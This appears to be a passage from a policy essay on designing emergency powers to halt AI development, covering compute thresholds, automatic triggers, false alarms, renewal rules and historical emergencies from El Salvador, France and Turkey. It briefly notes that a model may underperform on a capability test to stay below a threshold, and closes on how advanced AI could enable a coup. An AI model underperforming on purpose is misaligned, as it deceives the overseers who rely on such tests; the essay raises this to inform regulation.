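A computing limit also protects less as methods improve. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a company could train it without telling anyone. At ten times today's pace of progress, the same drop would take about five months.

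The MIRI draft should slow the decline in the computing needed to train AI, because it would ban most of the research that reduces it. A single discovery could still undo years of caution. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

Supporters can reply that officials will update the limits, since the draft would let the head of the treaty's technical body change them immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. This rule is sensible, but it is also provisional self-declaration, so the automatic limit would work in a fast takeoff only if an official was willing to act before getting approval.

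Limits on computing have a larger gap, because AI can improve without a big training run. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models. Their draft concentrates on training and gives countries 120 days to move their chips into monitored facilities. It could help prevent a fast takeoff but would be a poor response to one already under way.

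### False triggers and evasion

A rival could set off an automatic halt on purpose. Suppose a law stops every large training run in the country as soon as any model passes a test of research ability. A company in tenth place could train a model on the test's answers and stop the nine companies ahead of it. A foreign government could do the same by breaking into the reporting system and changing a test score.

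The law could remove the tenth company's motive by halting only the developer whose model passed. But if one company has reached a dangerous level, its closest competitors may have too, and they would keep working. A compromise would be to halt the first company at once and test the others within days.

Requiring two different kinds of evidence would make it harder to set off a response falsely. In the American missile warning system, satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor and radars tracked the missile itself. For AI, a data centre's electricity use could be checked against its computing records. Someone faking an alarm would have to falsify both, but the requirement would also make a dangerous project easier to hide, because suppressing either kind of evidence would prevent the automatic response.

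A company could also try to stay just below a threshold, for example by splitting a training run across many small clusters. The MIRI draft counts chips that work together as one cluster even if they are in different buildings, and forbids countries from breaking up clusters to avoid the limit. Those rules help only if inspectors know where the chips are. If the threshold depends on a capability test, the model may perform worse than it can, and the company that built it may not want to find out that it did.

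### One response for every alarm

Starting a bomber's engines is a reasonable response to almost any missile warning, because it may save the aircraft in a real attack and does little harm if the warning is false. The same is not true of using nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower's instructions show how easily a pre-written order can cover cases that call for different responses.

The same AI indicator could also trip for different reasons. A sudden rise in a data centre's computing might come from a model improving itself, a model that outsiders have stolen, or a popular new product. A halt on training would interrupt the self-improvement, but it would do nothing about copies of the stolen model elsewhere and would probably be unnecessary for the new product. Cutting the building's power might deal with more of the dangers, but it could also shut down a hospital's systems.

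The automatic step should therefore be useful in nearly all these cases. It could save the models and logs, block new training runs and send inspectors to the site. Someone who has looked at the evidence could then order a full shutdown. Waiting for this review delays the shutdown, but much less than starting the inspection from nothing would.

### Starting a measure and ending it

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas a stock exchange can reopen after 15 minutes, and the bomber crews of June 1980 were back in their barracks within about half an hour. William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, objected in 1979 to plans for firing land-based missiles on an electronic warning. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would have hit empty Soviet silos anyway, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

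Some measures are easy to reverse in principle but not in practice. Any participant in the Iran deal could start the return of sanctions, but removing them takes a new Security Council resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. An AI halt would have the same flaw if one official's signal could start it but only a treaty council could end it.

A regulator can reverse a halt caused by expired chip licences by issuing new ones, but only while its licensing office is working. If a cyberattack or a budget dispute closed the office, chips would stop working in universities and hospitals as well as in AI laboratories. Longer licences would reduce that risk but make a deliberate halt slower. With 90-day licences and evenly spread expiry dates, a chip would keep working for about 45 days on average after a government stopped renewals, which would be far too slow in a fast takeoff.

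Trading halts also benefit from an indicator that resets, because each trading day starts from a new closing price. A model that has passed a test doesn't lose the ability, so the condition for an AI halt could stay met forever.

### Automatic systems that set each other off

During the June 1980 alarm, a duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, such a conference required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff. The conference therefore extended the Pacific Command's alert, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

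Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond in kind. An unnamed American defence official would not rule out such a chain reaction and could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet Union later developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for launching a nuclear strike if, for example, atomic bombs had exploded and nobody could contact the leadership. A few people in a bunker would still have had to send the launch orders.

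One country's automatic AI halt could trigger another's. Suppose two countries each require large computing clusters to shut down automatically if their activity rises suddenly. If a false alarm stops the clusters in one country and customers move their work to the other, the sudden increase could trigger a shutdown there too, even with both systems working as designed.

The American command posts responded to the false alarms by keeping special voice circuits open all the time, so that officers could quickly identify a false display. AI regulators in different countries could keep a similar line open. A law could also disregard a rise in activity for two days after a halt elsewhere, but a dangerous project could then hide among the extra traffic. It would be safer to have inspectors check the rise than to ignore it.

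### The power to write the threshold

People still exercise discretion in an automatic system, but they do it earlier, when they choose the threshold. The drafters of the Iran nuclear deal settled much of the 2025 outcome in 2015. Nine of the Security Council's 15 members voted against continued sanctions relief, but a single veto from Britain or France would have brought the sanctions back even if the other 14 members had voted for relief.

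Technical limits can also favor some companies over others. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had used more computing than the MIRI draft would allow. People could keep using these models, and developers could train them further within a stricter limit of 10²³ operations, but nobody could build a new model as large. Companies that already had one would therefore keep an advantage over newcomers. The head of the technical body could also exempt activities judged safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

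A minister could stop a particular company without inventing an emergency. The minister would only need to get the threshold for an automatic halt lowered a year earlier, in a technical annex that few people read, to a level the company was about to reach. Once the halt began, the minister could say the law had required it, and a review that checked only whether the company had crossed the threshold would find nothing wrong.

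Changes to a threshold need the same scrutiny as a declaration of emergency. Whoever proposes a change should have to publish the reasons and a list of the companies and government projects it would stop or spare. Urgent changes could take effect at once, as in the MIRI draft, but lapse unless a separate body confirmed them.

Publishing thresholds makes them easier to evade, but keeping them secret is worse because the people a rule affects cannot challenge it. The existence of Eisenhower's instructions became public only in the early 1980s, more than 20 years after he approved them, so Congress and voters could not debate them while he was in office. An AI law could make the pass mark and the consequences of reaching it public, and let the testing institute keep the questions secret.

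## Fixed terms and renewal

Under a fixed term, the government must win a vote to keep its emergency powers, whether a minister declared the emergency or a threshold triggered it. Without a fixed term, the powers continue until opponents win a vote to end them.

Some laws strictly limit how long an emergency can last. In the Roman Republic, a consul could respond to a crisis by appointing someone else as dictator for up to six months. About ninety dictators served over 300 years and none overstayed, according to the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). Poland's constitution lets the president declare an emergency for up to 90 days, with one extension of up to 60. Such limits are hard to abuse, but they end the emergency powers even if the danger continues, and Ackerman thinks officials would then be tempted to break the law. He would let legislators renew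 an emergency as often as they liked, but make each renewal harder to win than the last.

### Renewals that need ever larger majorities

Ackerman wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the main power he had in mind was detaining suspects on weaker evidence than the law normally requires. His proposal lets a president or prime minister act alone only until the legislature can meet.

| Stage | Who must agree | How long it lasts |
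|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The president or prime minister alone | 1 week, or 2 if the legislature is not in session |
| First vote | A simple majority | 2–3 months |
| Second vote | 60% | 2 months |
| Third vote | 70% | 2 months |
| Every later vote | 80% | 2 months |

The exact figures matter less than the fact that they rise. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, Ackerman wrote that he had "no stake in these particular details."

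Each renewal vote forces politicians to debate whether the emergency is still necessary. As the majority required for renewal rises, a smaller minority can end the emergency, which makes it harder for the governing party to campaign as the country's saviour. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who are afraid of looking weak can support the emergency at first, then defend a later vote against it by pointing to their earlier votes for it.

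A government that needs opposition votes has a strong reason to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. These committees would see all the government's documents immediately and report to the legislature before each vote. In an AI emergency, this would let opposition legislators see the test results the government relied on to order a halt.

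Ackerman also deals with governments that let an emergency lapse and declare a new one the next day. The majority needed for a new emergency would start at the level required when the old one ended and fall by ten points every two months, so a government that had just failed to reach 80% could not start again with 51%.

South Africa's constitution already contains a simple version of a rising vote threshold for extending emergencies. An emergency lasts up to 21 days, parliament can first extend it by up to three months with a simple majority, and every later extension needs 60%. Ackerman welcomed the idea but thought the 60% threshold was too low. In 1999, the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5%), enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without votes from any other party.

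### Survival or reassurance

Ackerman distinguishes threats to the state's survival from those that require it to reassure its citizens afterward. An invasion or a coup could replace the government, so a strict limit on emergency powers might prevent the state from surviving. Article 16 of the French constitution follows this reasoning, letting the president take whatever measures the situation requires and decide when to stop. Charles de Gaulle used it against an attempted military revolt in 1961 and drew criticism for keeping it in force for months after the revolt failed.

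A terrorist attack might kill hundreds of thousands of people, but Ackerman argues that the terrorists would not take over the government. The surviving government would have to show frightened people that it was preventing a second attack. The main danger to the constitution would come later, from politicians who used the public's fear to keep their new powers. Ackerman designed the rising majorities for renewal to address this danger.

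An AI emergency could be of either kind. After an incident like the July break-in, the government would mostly need to find out what happened and reassure people that it could prevent a repeat. A feedback loop that left nobody in control of the most capable AI systems would threaten the survival of any government, and there might be no calm period afterwards in which to restore ordinary law.

Officials may not know at first which kind of threat they face, and a minister who wants wide powers has a reason to call every alarm a threat to survival. Ackerman accepts that unlimited powers may be a plausible response to such a threat. With AI, however, those powers could create a second threat to the constitution, because the government could use the AI systems it seized to stay in power. The severity of a fast takeoff is therefore a better argument for a long halt than for broad powers.

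Ackerman's trigger is harder to adapt. He would allow a declaration only after an actual attack, because security services always report serious dangers and usually keep the evidence secret. If a "clear and present danger" were enough, a prime minister could find grounds almost any day. Secret forecasts about AI could be used the same way, but a law that waited for a catastrophe would be useless in a fast takeoff. An AI clause therefore has to do without a trigger that everyone can see, and depends more on independent checks and short terms.

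Requiring a larger majority for each renewal also suits a danger that fades. Ackerman expects people to judge the risk of terrorism more calmly as months pass without a second attack. But a halted AI model is as capable after six months as it was on the first day, and by then a foreign laboratory may have built another. The required majority would rise while the danger stayed the same or grew.

This is a serious weakness, but if fewer than 80% of legislators voted to extend a halt, an ordinary majority could still pass a permanent law on AI training, with the usual debate and court challenges. Requiring a larger majority for each extension would move the handling of a long-lasting danger from emergency law to ordinary law, provided the legislature could write a good law in about six months.

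### Too broad and too short

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object that Ackerman would grant sweeping powers for a short time, even though preventing terrorism takes "narrow but constant power." Better surveillance would be more useful before an attack than after it. The AI equivalents are resident inspectors and secure logs, which a government needs before any alarm and should be able to get without declaring an emergency.

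They also doubt that the emergencies would be short. If attacks came every five years and each led to six months of emergency rule, the country would spend a tenth of its time under it. After each new attack, people would conclude that the previous powers had been too weak, and legislators would remove some of the limits. If the end date were published, attackers would also know how long to wait. In an AI halt, a company could prepare a large training run to start the morning after the term expired.

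Tribe and Gudridge's most direct objection to requiring rising majorities for renewal draws on research into group decisions. People who mostly agree tend to become more extreme when they deliberate together, and doubters may keep quiet. Tribe and Gudridge worry that repeated votes and higher thresholds could push undecided legislators into the majority, making renewal easier.

Ackerman, in *This Is Not a War*, replies that the research they cite deals with juries, whose members are new to making decisions together, while politicians spend years listening to competing arguments and are harder to sway. He adds that constitutions already use large majorities to cool tempers, such as the two thirds of Congress needed to override a president's veto. If such rules made groups more extreme, they would make overrides more likely, and nobody proposes abolishing them for that reason.

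Ackerman's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but it assumes a legislature with a real opposition. He is less convincing on the length of the emergency. He says the authorities need weeks after an attack to identify which suspects matter, and that competent terrorists may have planned a second strike before the first. Tribe and Gudridge answer that nothing suggests the following months are more dangerous than any others. In an AI emergency, the weeks after an alarm probably would be more dangerous, because a second laboratory may be close behind the first.

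The law professor David Cole, who criticised Ackerman's proposal in *The Priority of Morality* (2004), also raised the problem that different powers may need different time limits. In his reply, Ackerman defends a single vote on the whole package every two months. He argues that with many separate votes, the public would lose track of who had extended what, and officials could quietly keep the powers they liked. Cole's point is stronger for AI than it was for terrorism, because a time limit that is safe for one power can be dangerous for another.

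### How much progress fits into a term

The amount of AI progress during a term is the term's length multiplied by the pace of progress. If progress runs ten times faster than before, a 60-day grant of emergency powers covers as much progress as 600 days, or about 20 months, did at the old pace. To cover only 60 days' worth at the old pace, the grant would have to end after six days.

| Pace of progress | Progress during a 60-day term, at the old pace | Term that covers 60 days' worth |
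|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2 months | 60 days |
| 2× | 4 months | 30 days |
| 5× | 10 months | 12 days |
| 10× | 20 months | 6 days |

These figures assume that AI work continues during the emergency, as it would if the government took over a laboratory. A 60-day takeover could then put the government 20 months ahead of the companies it had halted. By the time legislators voted on renewal, the government's systems could be far more powerful than they were at the first vote.

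If AI progress were running at ten times its old pace and a halt stopped nine tenths of it, the rest would continue at about the old pace, and 60 days would again bring only about 60 days' worth of progress. A long term is therefore much less risky for a thorough halt than for a takeover, though the order still becomes outdated if developers abroad keep going.

A legislature can vote within six days. Congress declared war on Japan one day after the attack on Pearl Harbor (Canaparo and Larkin 2023, *The Constitution and Emergencies*). But those legislators, like South Korea's in 2024, could judge the situation without an expert. On day six of an AI halt, even a well-prepared verifier would still be examining the records, with its finding due on day ten. Legislators would have to rely on the minister's account, perhaps with a judge's opinion on whether the evidence, if true, would justify a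 halt.

Six-day terms would also require ten votes in 60 days. If the majority required for renewal rose on the same compressed schedule, it would reach 80% by day 18. Just over a fifth of legislators could then end a justified halt eight days after the first independent finding, and some of them might represent districts that depend on AI companies.

The first term should therefore last about two weeks, which would give the verifier time to report and the legislature time to debate the report. That is a reasonable compromise for a halt. In a takeover, however, two weeks at a tenfold pace would give the government more than four months of progress, and a shorter term would not leave time for a proper check. Changing the end date therefore cannot make takeovers safe, which is another reason to leave them out of an emergency clause.

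### Dates, events and measured progress

Under a calendar term, companies, judges and police all know when the power ends, and nobody can delay that date by disputing whether a test has been met. But a term set years earlier may be far too long or too short for the pace of AI progress when the emergency comes.

A law could instead end the emergency when a specified event occurs, such as an institute certifying that the dangerous model is secure. This would match the emergency's length more closely to the danger, but whoever certifies the event controls how long the emergency lasts. The June order against Anthropic ended only when the government was satisfied. Some events may also never happen. Ackerman warned that a "war on terrorism" could have no end, because no surrender or treaty would mark it. An emergency that lasts "until advanced AI is safe" would have the same flaw.

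A term measured in AI progress would shorten automatically as progress sped up, but it would be absurd for a halt, because the halt would last longer the better it worked. If the powers expired after 60 days' worth of progress and the halt stopped all progress, they would never expire.

Drafters could avoid this by measuring the pace once, when the emergency began, and using it to set a calendar date. A minister who wanted a longer term would have a reason to report a slower pace, so someone else would have to measure it. METR needed eleven weeks for its estimate at Anthropic, so the estimate would have to be ready before the emergency began. Given these problems, a fixed date seems the best outer limit, and an event such as a negative finding by the verifier could end the emergency sooner.

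Fixed terms can also differ by type of emergency. Canada's Emergencies Act sets terms of 30 days for public order emergencies, 60 for international ones, 90 for natural disasters and 120 for war. A similar law for AI could set a longer term for a halt than for a power to enter and search a laboratory.

### El Salvador's monthly renewals

In El Salvador, a state of emergency lapses after a short term unless the legislature votes to extend it. The country declared a 30-day state of emergency on 27 March 2022, during President Nayib Bukele's campaign against criminal gangs. The Legislative Assembly has extended it every month since. The 54th extension ran until 27 September 2026, four and a half years after the declaration, according to Dinero (2026).

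| Extension | Date of vote | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | December 2022 | 67 of 84 |
| 27th | June 2024 | 57 of 60 |
| 51st | May 2026 | 57, with 1 against |
| 54th | August 2026 | 57 |

Ackerman's 80% rule would have applied by December 2022 and required 68 votes. *El Salvador Extends Emergency Rule to Gang Attacks* (The Tico Times, 2022) reports a result one vote short of that, which would have ended the emergency, though the government might have found one more supporter if it had needed one. By June 2024 the Assembly had fewer seats and the ruling party and its allies held 95% of them, so the rule would not have prevented an extension.

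An election came between the two votes, so the larger majority isn't evidence for Tribe and Gudridge's fear that repeated voting would make legislators more extreme. Ackerman's oversight committees would also have had trouble, because only three deputies from outside the governing bloc were available to serve on them.

El Salvador's Legislative Assembly often extended the state of emergency without debate. The June 2024 extension passed with none, according to Confidencial's *Bukele Extends State of Emergency in El Salvador*. El Salvador Now's *State of Exception Extended Through January 2026* (2025) describes the request to skip normal legislative procedure as customary. In March 2024, the Assembly's president, Ernesto Castro, promised to keep voting for extensions "as many times as necessary," JURIST reported in *El Salvador legislature approves request to extend state of emergency* (2024).

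El Salvador's state of exception suspends three constitutional guarantees, including the right to a defence, according to The Tico Times' *El Salvador Extends State of Exception for 51st Time* (2026). The authorities have detained more than 91,000 people, many without warrants or enough evidence, according to *Four Years of Ongoing Human Rights Violations in El Salvador* (2026) by WOLA, a human rights organisation in Washington.

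The policy is also popular. Dinero reports that during the August debate, legislators heard that the country had gone 202 days without a murder so far that year. Supporters can cite the low murder rate as proof that the emergency works and must continue, but a rise in murders would also have been an argument for renewing it.

An AI halt would be even easier to defend this way. If no disaster happened, the minister could say the halt had prevented one, and nobody could easily show otherwise. Automatic expiry gives no protection if the legislature always votes to renew, so someone outside the governing majority has to be able to refuse renewal. An AI clause could give that power to a verifier, whose confirmation the legislature would need before voting on renewal.

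### American emergencies that renew with a signature

Because presidents can renew emergencies alone under the US National Emergencies Act, 41 were still active in June 2023, according to Canaparo and Larkin. The oldest was 43 years old, and nine others were more than 20.

The National Emergencies Act required both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. Congress ignored this requirement for more than 40 years, as Elizabeth Goitein recounts in *Emergency Powers*. Courts offered no remedy. A clause on AI emergencies can avoid this problem by ending the powers if Congress misses a vote.

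In 2019, Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency over the border wall. Twelve Republican senators joined the first attempt, but Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. In practice, American law requires a large majority to end an emergency against the president's wishes, whereas Ackerman's proposal would require one to continue it. Even if Congress ended an emergency, Ackerman notes, the president could declare a new one.

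Governments can also use old emergencies for new purposes. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950 during the Korean War, and a later administration used it as the legal basis for an embargo against Cuba. In 2022, the Biden administration relied on the COVID-19 emergency to justify canceling student debt. Similarly, a government could use an emergency declared over one AI model against a different company years later. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring every declaration to name the models and facilities it covers, and requiring a new finding to add others.

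Goitein nevertheless finds that presidents abused the Act remarkably rarely before 2019. They used emergency powers mainly to impose economic sanctions, which Congress was content to leave to them. But this restraint was a habit that the law did not require. Many reform bills share the ARTICLE ONE Act's 30-day limit and would also stop senators from blocking a vote with delaying tactics. Congress could then approve an emergency for up to a year at a time. Canaparo and Larkin want an absolute limit of two years. If AI progress became ten times faster, a year-long approval would cover ten years of progress at the earlier pace, so an AI clause would need much shorter extensions than a general reform allows.

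### The tariffs that ended on day 150

A fixed term ended a major US tariff in July 2026, even though the president had made tariffs a central policy. On 20 February, the Supreme Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. Trump then used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president respond to a "fundamental international payments problem" with tariffs of up to 15% for at most 150 days. A 10% tariff on most imports began on 24 February, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026).

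The president could not extend the tariff alone. Congress did not extend it, and it expired on 24 July, as American Action Forum's *Farewell Section 122 Tariffs* records. Ending it required no lawsuit or veto override. The 41 emergencies, by contrast, stay in force when Congress does nothing.

The administration had been preparing replacements from the start. *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs*, a law firm's alert, described planned investigations under Section 301, the part of the same Act that deals with unfair foreign trade practices. By early July, Thompson Coburn's *Emerging Tariff Framework Post-Section 122* (2026) had outlined the intended replacements. After the expiry, BRG's *Beyond the Surcharge* described a move to "more durable authorities", namely Section 301 and Section 232, which covers imports that threaten national security.

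The administration did not need a new declaration under Section 122, because it could use other laws. Its earlier emergency declarations remained in force after the Supreme Court's ruling and continued to support measures other than tariffs, according to *Understanding the New Section 122 Tariffs* (2026).

The 150-day limit still had some effect, because the replacement powers require investigations and official findings that Section 122 does not. But it limited only one legal power, so the policy could continue under others. Ackerman argued in 2004 that a president with broader powers elsewhere would ignore a carefully limited emergency law, and he wanted Congress to repeal the competing powers when it passed the new law. A strict 30-day limit in an AI clause would do little if, on day 31, the Commerce Secretary could send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The clause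 would have to bar officials from using other laws to continue the same halt on the same evidence.

### What a six-week delay buys

A halt can postpone danger by much less time than the halt lasts. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Their median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks.

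A small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors are still training. A compulsory halt would also apply to domestic competitors, but if it covered only training, companies could continue other research and apply the results as soon as the halt ended.

The six weeks may be worth more to Anthropic than estimated. Its staff get that long to secure their systems before training starts, nearly as long as the whole July investigation took. Everyone else preparing for dangerous AI gets only two or three extra days.

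Anthropic promised to pause for "at least" six weeks, and the company decides when to resume. Emergency powers granted for a fixed term expire on a set date, so the government has to finish its work by then or justify more time. A 30-day halt would postpone danger by about two days if the proportion were the same as for Anthropic's delay. Before renewing such a halt, legislators could ask the minister what work the extra time was for, and check at the next vote whether anyone had done it.

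## How temporary powers over AI could become permanent

A fixed term on emergency powers protects people only while someone is able and willing to refuse a renewal. Once nobody can end the powers in practice, the country is under permanent emergency rule.

How long an emergency has lasted is a poor guide to whether temporary powers have become permanent. The United States has more than 50 national emergencies in force, but presidents have mostly used them for economic sanctions, and judges can still rule against the president, as the Supreme Court did over tariffs in February 2026. The Fulcrum's *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise*, an opinion piece from the reform group Issue One, therefore overstates the problem when it calls the result "a system of permanent emergency government". By contrast, a government that jailed the country's judges might establish permanent emergency rule within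 weeks.

Legislators can make temporary powers permanent by renewing them indefinitely or by copying them into ordinary law, where they no longer need renewal. A government can also use the powers to disable the courts, legislators or opponents who could end them.

### Renewal without end

El Salvador's monthly renewals are the clearest recent case of legislators repeatedly extending an emergency. According to The Fulcrum, Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, declared an economic emergency in 2016, renewed it repeatedly and ruled by decree.

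A government can also prolong an emergency by changing the reason for it. Hungary has had successive, sometimes overlapping states of emergency since 2015, first over migration, then over COVID-19 and then over the war in Ukraine. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* notes that the powers often had nothing to do with the crisis that justified them. A government could do this repeatedly with AI, because laboratories release new models every few months and it could cite each one to justify a new declaration.

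Opposition parties sometimes support longer emergencies. On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande said that France's emergency powers, in force since the Paris terrorist attacks of the previous November, would lapse on 26 July. He said that using them indefinitely would mean France was "no longer a republic". Hours later an attacker drove a truck into a crowd in Nice. The next day Hollande asked for three more months, and opposition legislators got parliament to double that to six, according to Human Rights Watch's *Prolonged Emergency State Threatens Rights* (2016). Ackerman's rule that each extension needs a larger majority depends on an opposition that wants the emergency to end, but the opposition may want to prolong it just after an attack or an AI disaster.

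### How France made its emergency powers permanent

France's emergency lasted almost two years, and parliament extended it six times. Every substantial amendment tightened the restrictions, according to *The State of Emergency in France* (2018). Officials took about 10,000 measures, including more than 4,400 house searches and 754 house arrests. They also used the powers for purposes other than fighting terrorism. In a sample of 775 court decisions, about 9% of the people challenging a measure were political activists, some of whom the authorities had barred from demonstrations.

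France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new statute put versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials no longer needed a state of emergency to set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict a suspect's movements or search homes. Some of the new powers were milder. During the emergency, officials could confine people to their homes for part of the day, while the new law let them forbid a suspect to leave town, according to DW's *France's new anti-terror law explained*.

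Because these powers were new and went so far, parliament at first set them to expire at the end of 2020 and required a yearly evaluation. The pandemic then delayed the government's bill on their future, so parliament moved the expiry date to 31 July 2021. The day before that deadline, the Journal officiel's *Loi no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (2021) repealed the expiry clause, making the powers permanent.

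The government argued for making the powers permanent because they had proved very useful, people seldom challenged them, judges seldom overturned them, and the terrorist threat remained, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à la prévention d'actes de terrorisme* (2021). The Senate's law committee agreed, having wanted to make them permanent in December 2020, and complained that the delay had served no purpose, according to the Sénat's *Le projet de loi relatif à la prévention d'actes de terrorisme* (2021).

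*The State of Emergency in France* treats the French case as a textbook example of exceptional powers becoming normal. It is not permanent emergency rule in the strict sense, since France is still a democracy and its parliament could repeal the law. Ackerman's scheme is also supposed to move lasting dangers into ordinary law. But the way it happened in France should worry anyone drafting an AI clause. Legislators had to decide in 2015 whether there was an emergency, but by 2021 they were deciding whether the powers were useful, which is a weaker test because officials will find almost any power useful. A low rate of successful challenges is weak evidence too, since it could mean that officials were careful or that judges were deferential.

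A minister with temporary authority to halt training runs could argue after three years that it should be made permanent. That might be the right policy. Legislators could avoid adopting it by default by having someone outside the ministry write the evaluation, and by asking whether a narrower power would do the same job.

### Disabling the people who could end it

After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey declared a state of emergency. The government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019).

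During the emergency, Turkey also adopted constitutional changes that replaced its parliamentary system with a presidential one. The Israel Democracy Institute says there was little public debate and that political activity was tightly restricted. When the emergency ended in 2018, Erdoğan could still govern by decree. An expiry date would have helped little, because the government had used the emergency period to rewrite the rules that would apply afterwards.

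Hungary's government repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency provisions, which widened its own powers and reduced oversight. Venezuela's government used emergency powers to sideline members of parliament after the opposition won a majority. The Israel Democracy Institute chose five countries that had all moved away from stable democracy, so its cases show how emergency powers can help dismantle a democracy but not how often this happens. The institute notes that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

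### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative. If the chance of erosion were 2% in an ordinary year, it would be 3.5% in a year with an emergency, and the great majority of emergencies would still pass without erosion.

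The estimate is also fairly uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put it at 59%. The data contain only 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down, so modest adjustments to the method could change the estimate. But those declines were serious. The two researchers wrote for Good Authority that 86% of the declines that coincided with a state of emergency ended in the collapse of democracy.

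The bigger difficulty is telling whether emergencies cause democratic decline. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, and would probably have weakened them anyway. Suppose 20 of 100 democracies have such a leader. With or without an emergency, each of those 20 has a 10% chance of decline in a given year, and each of the other 80 has a 1% chance. If half of the 20 and a fifth of the 80 declare emergencies, about 4.5% of the countries with an emergency will decline, against 2.2% of those without. Emergencies would seem to double the risk even though they have no effect in this example.

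Lührmann and Rooney took account of economic development and inequality, among other things, but a leader's intentions are much harder to measure. The 2019 version of their paper compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Other factors can also cause both an emergency and democratic decline. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments are more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil if there is also an economic crisis, which can damage a democracy on its own.

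The harm that emergencies do to democracy seems to depend a lot on their cause. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. It found that emergencies over domestic, man-made events were associated with democratic decline, while those over natural disasters were not. If the legal powers alone caused the decline, one would expect some decline after natural disasters too. Either the political conflict behind man-made emergencies causes much of the decline, or governments find it easier to abuse their powers when they have opponents to blame. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorist attacks harm democracy mainly by encouraging the growth of the state's security apparatus and by poisoning politics, and less through emergency powers.

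An AI emergency would fall into the more worrying of Peltz's categories. It would be man-made and, at least in the country with the laboratory, domestic. A minister would have a company to blame, and people would probably disagree about how bad the danger was.

Cause and effect are easier to separate in the evidence on how much power the law grants, because most governments can't rewrite the constitution just before declaring an emergency. In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) studied how long countries took to return to their earlier level of civil liberties and institutional quality after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more extra power, and some countries may never recover in practice. Countries that write strong emergency powers into their constitutions may differ in other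 ways, but the pattern supports keeping the powers in an AI clause small.

Constitutional limits on emergency powers are often not enough, because governments can break them. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, as unconstitutional, including emergencies that outlasted the constitution's maximum term. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies did. Surprisingly, emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. Perhaps governments that expected to lose the vote went ahead without it, or perhaps each extra requirement is one more rule to break. Either way, requiring another body's approval in an emergency clause for AI might not make the clause safer.

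### Thresholds that stay crossed

An emergency power tied to what AI developers can build might never expire, because knowledge of how to build a model doesn't go away as a flood or a war can. Suppose a clause keeps a halt in force for as long as any company in the country can build a model that does most AI research unaided. Deleting the first such model wouldn't end the halt, because its developer could train another. Other companies would reach the same level as methods improved and chips got cheaper, so the halt would become harder to end each year. The minister could keep it in force forever without lying or winning a vote.

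A vague condition can also make a temporary power permanent. According to Perez, Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets an agency intervene "when necessary", even if the system's operator has not failed to act. An official can nearly always argue that intervention is still necessary.

In 2018, France's Constitutional Council dealt with a similar problem involving orders that restrict where a terrorism suspect may go. It limited the orders to 12 months in total, whether or not the months were consecutive. According to the Sénat, the Council's commentary added that such an order cannot be kept in place for as long as the threat lasts, however grave the threat is. The government had to find another way to deal with a suspect who was still dangerous after 12 months. An AI clause could likewise treat a crossed threshold as a reason to start a halt but never as a sufficient reason to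 continue one.

### More power than the checks can match

A government that took over a leading AI laboratory might not need to renew its powers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of an established democracy. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the country, and either group can refuse. In South Korea in 2024, hesitation among the security forces helped legislators stop martial law.

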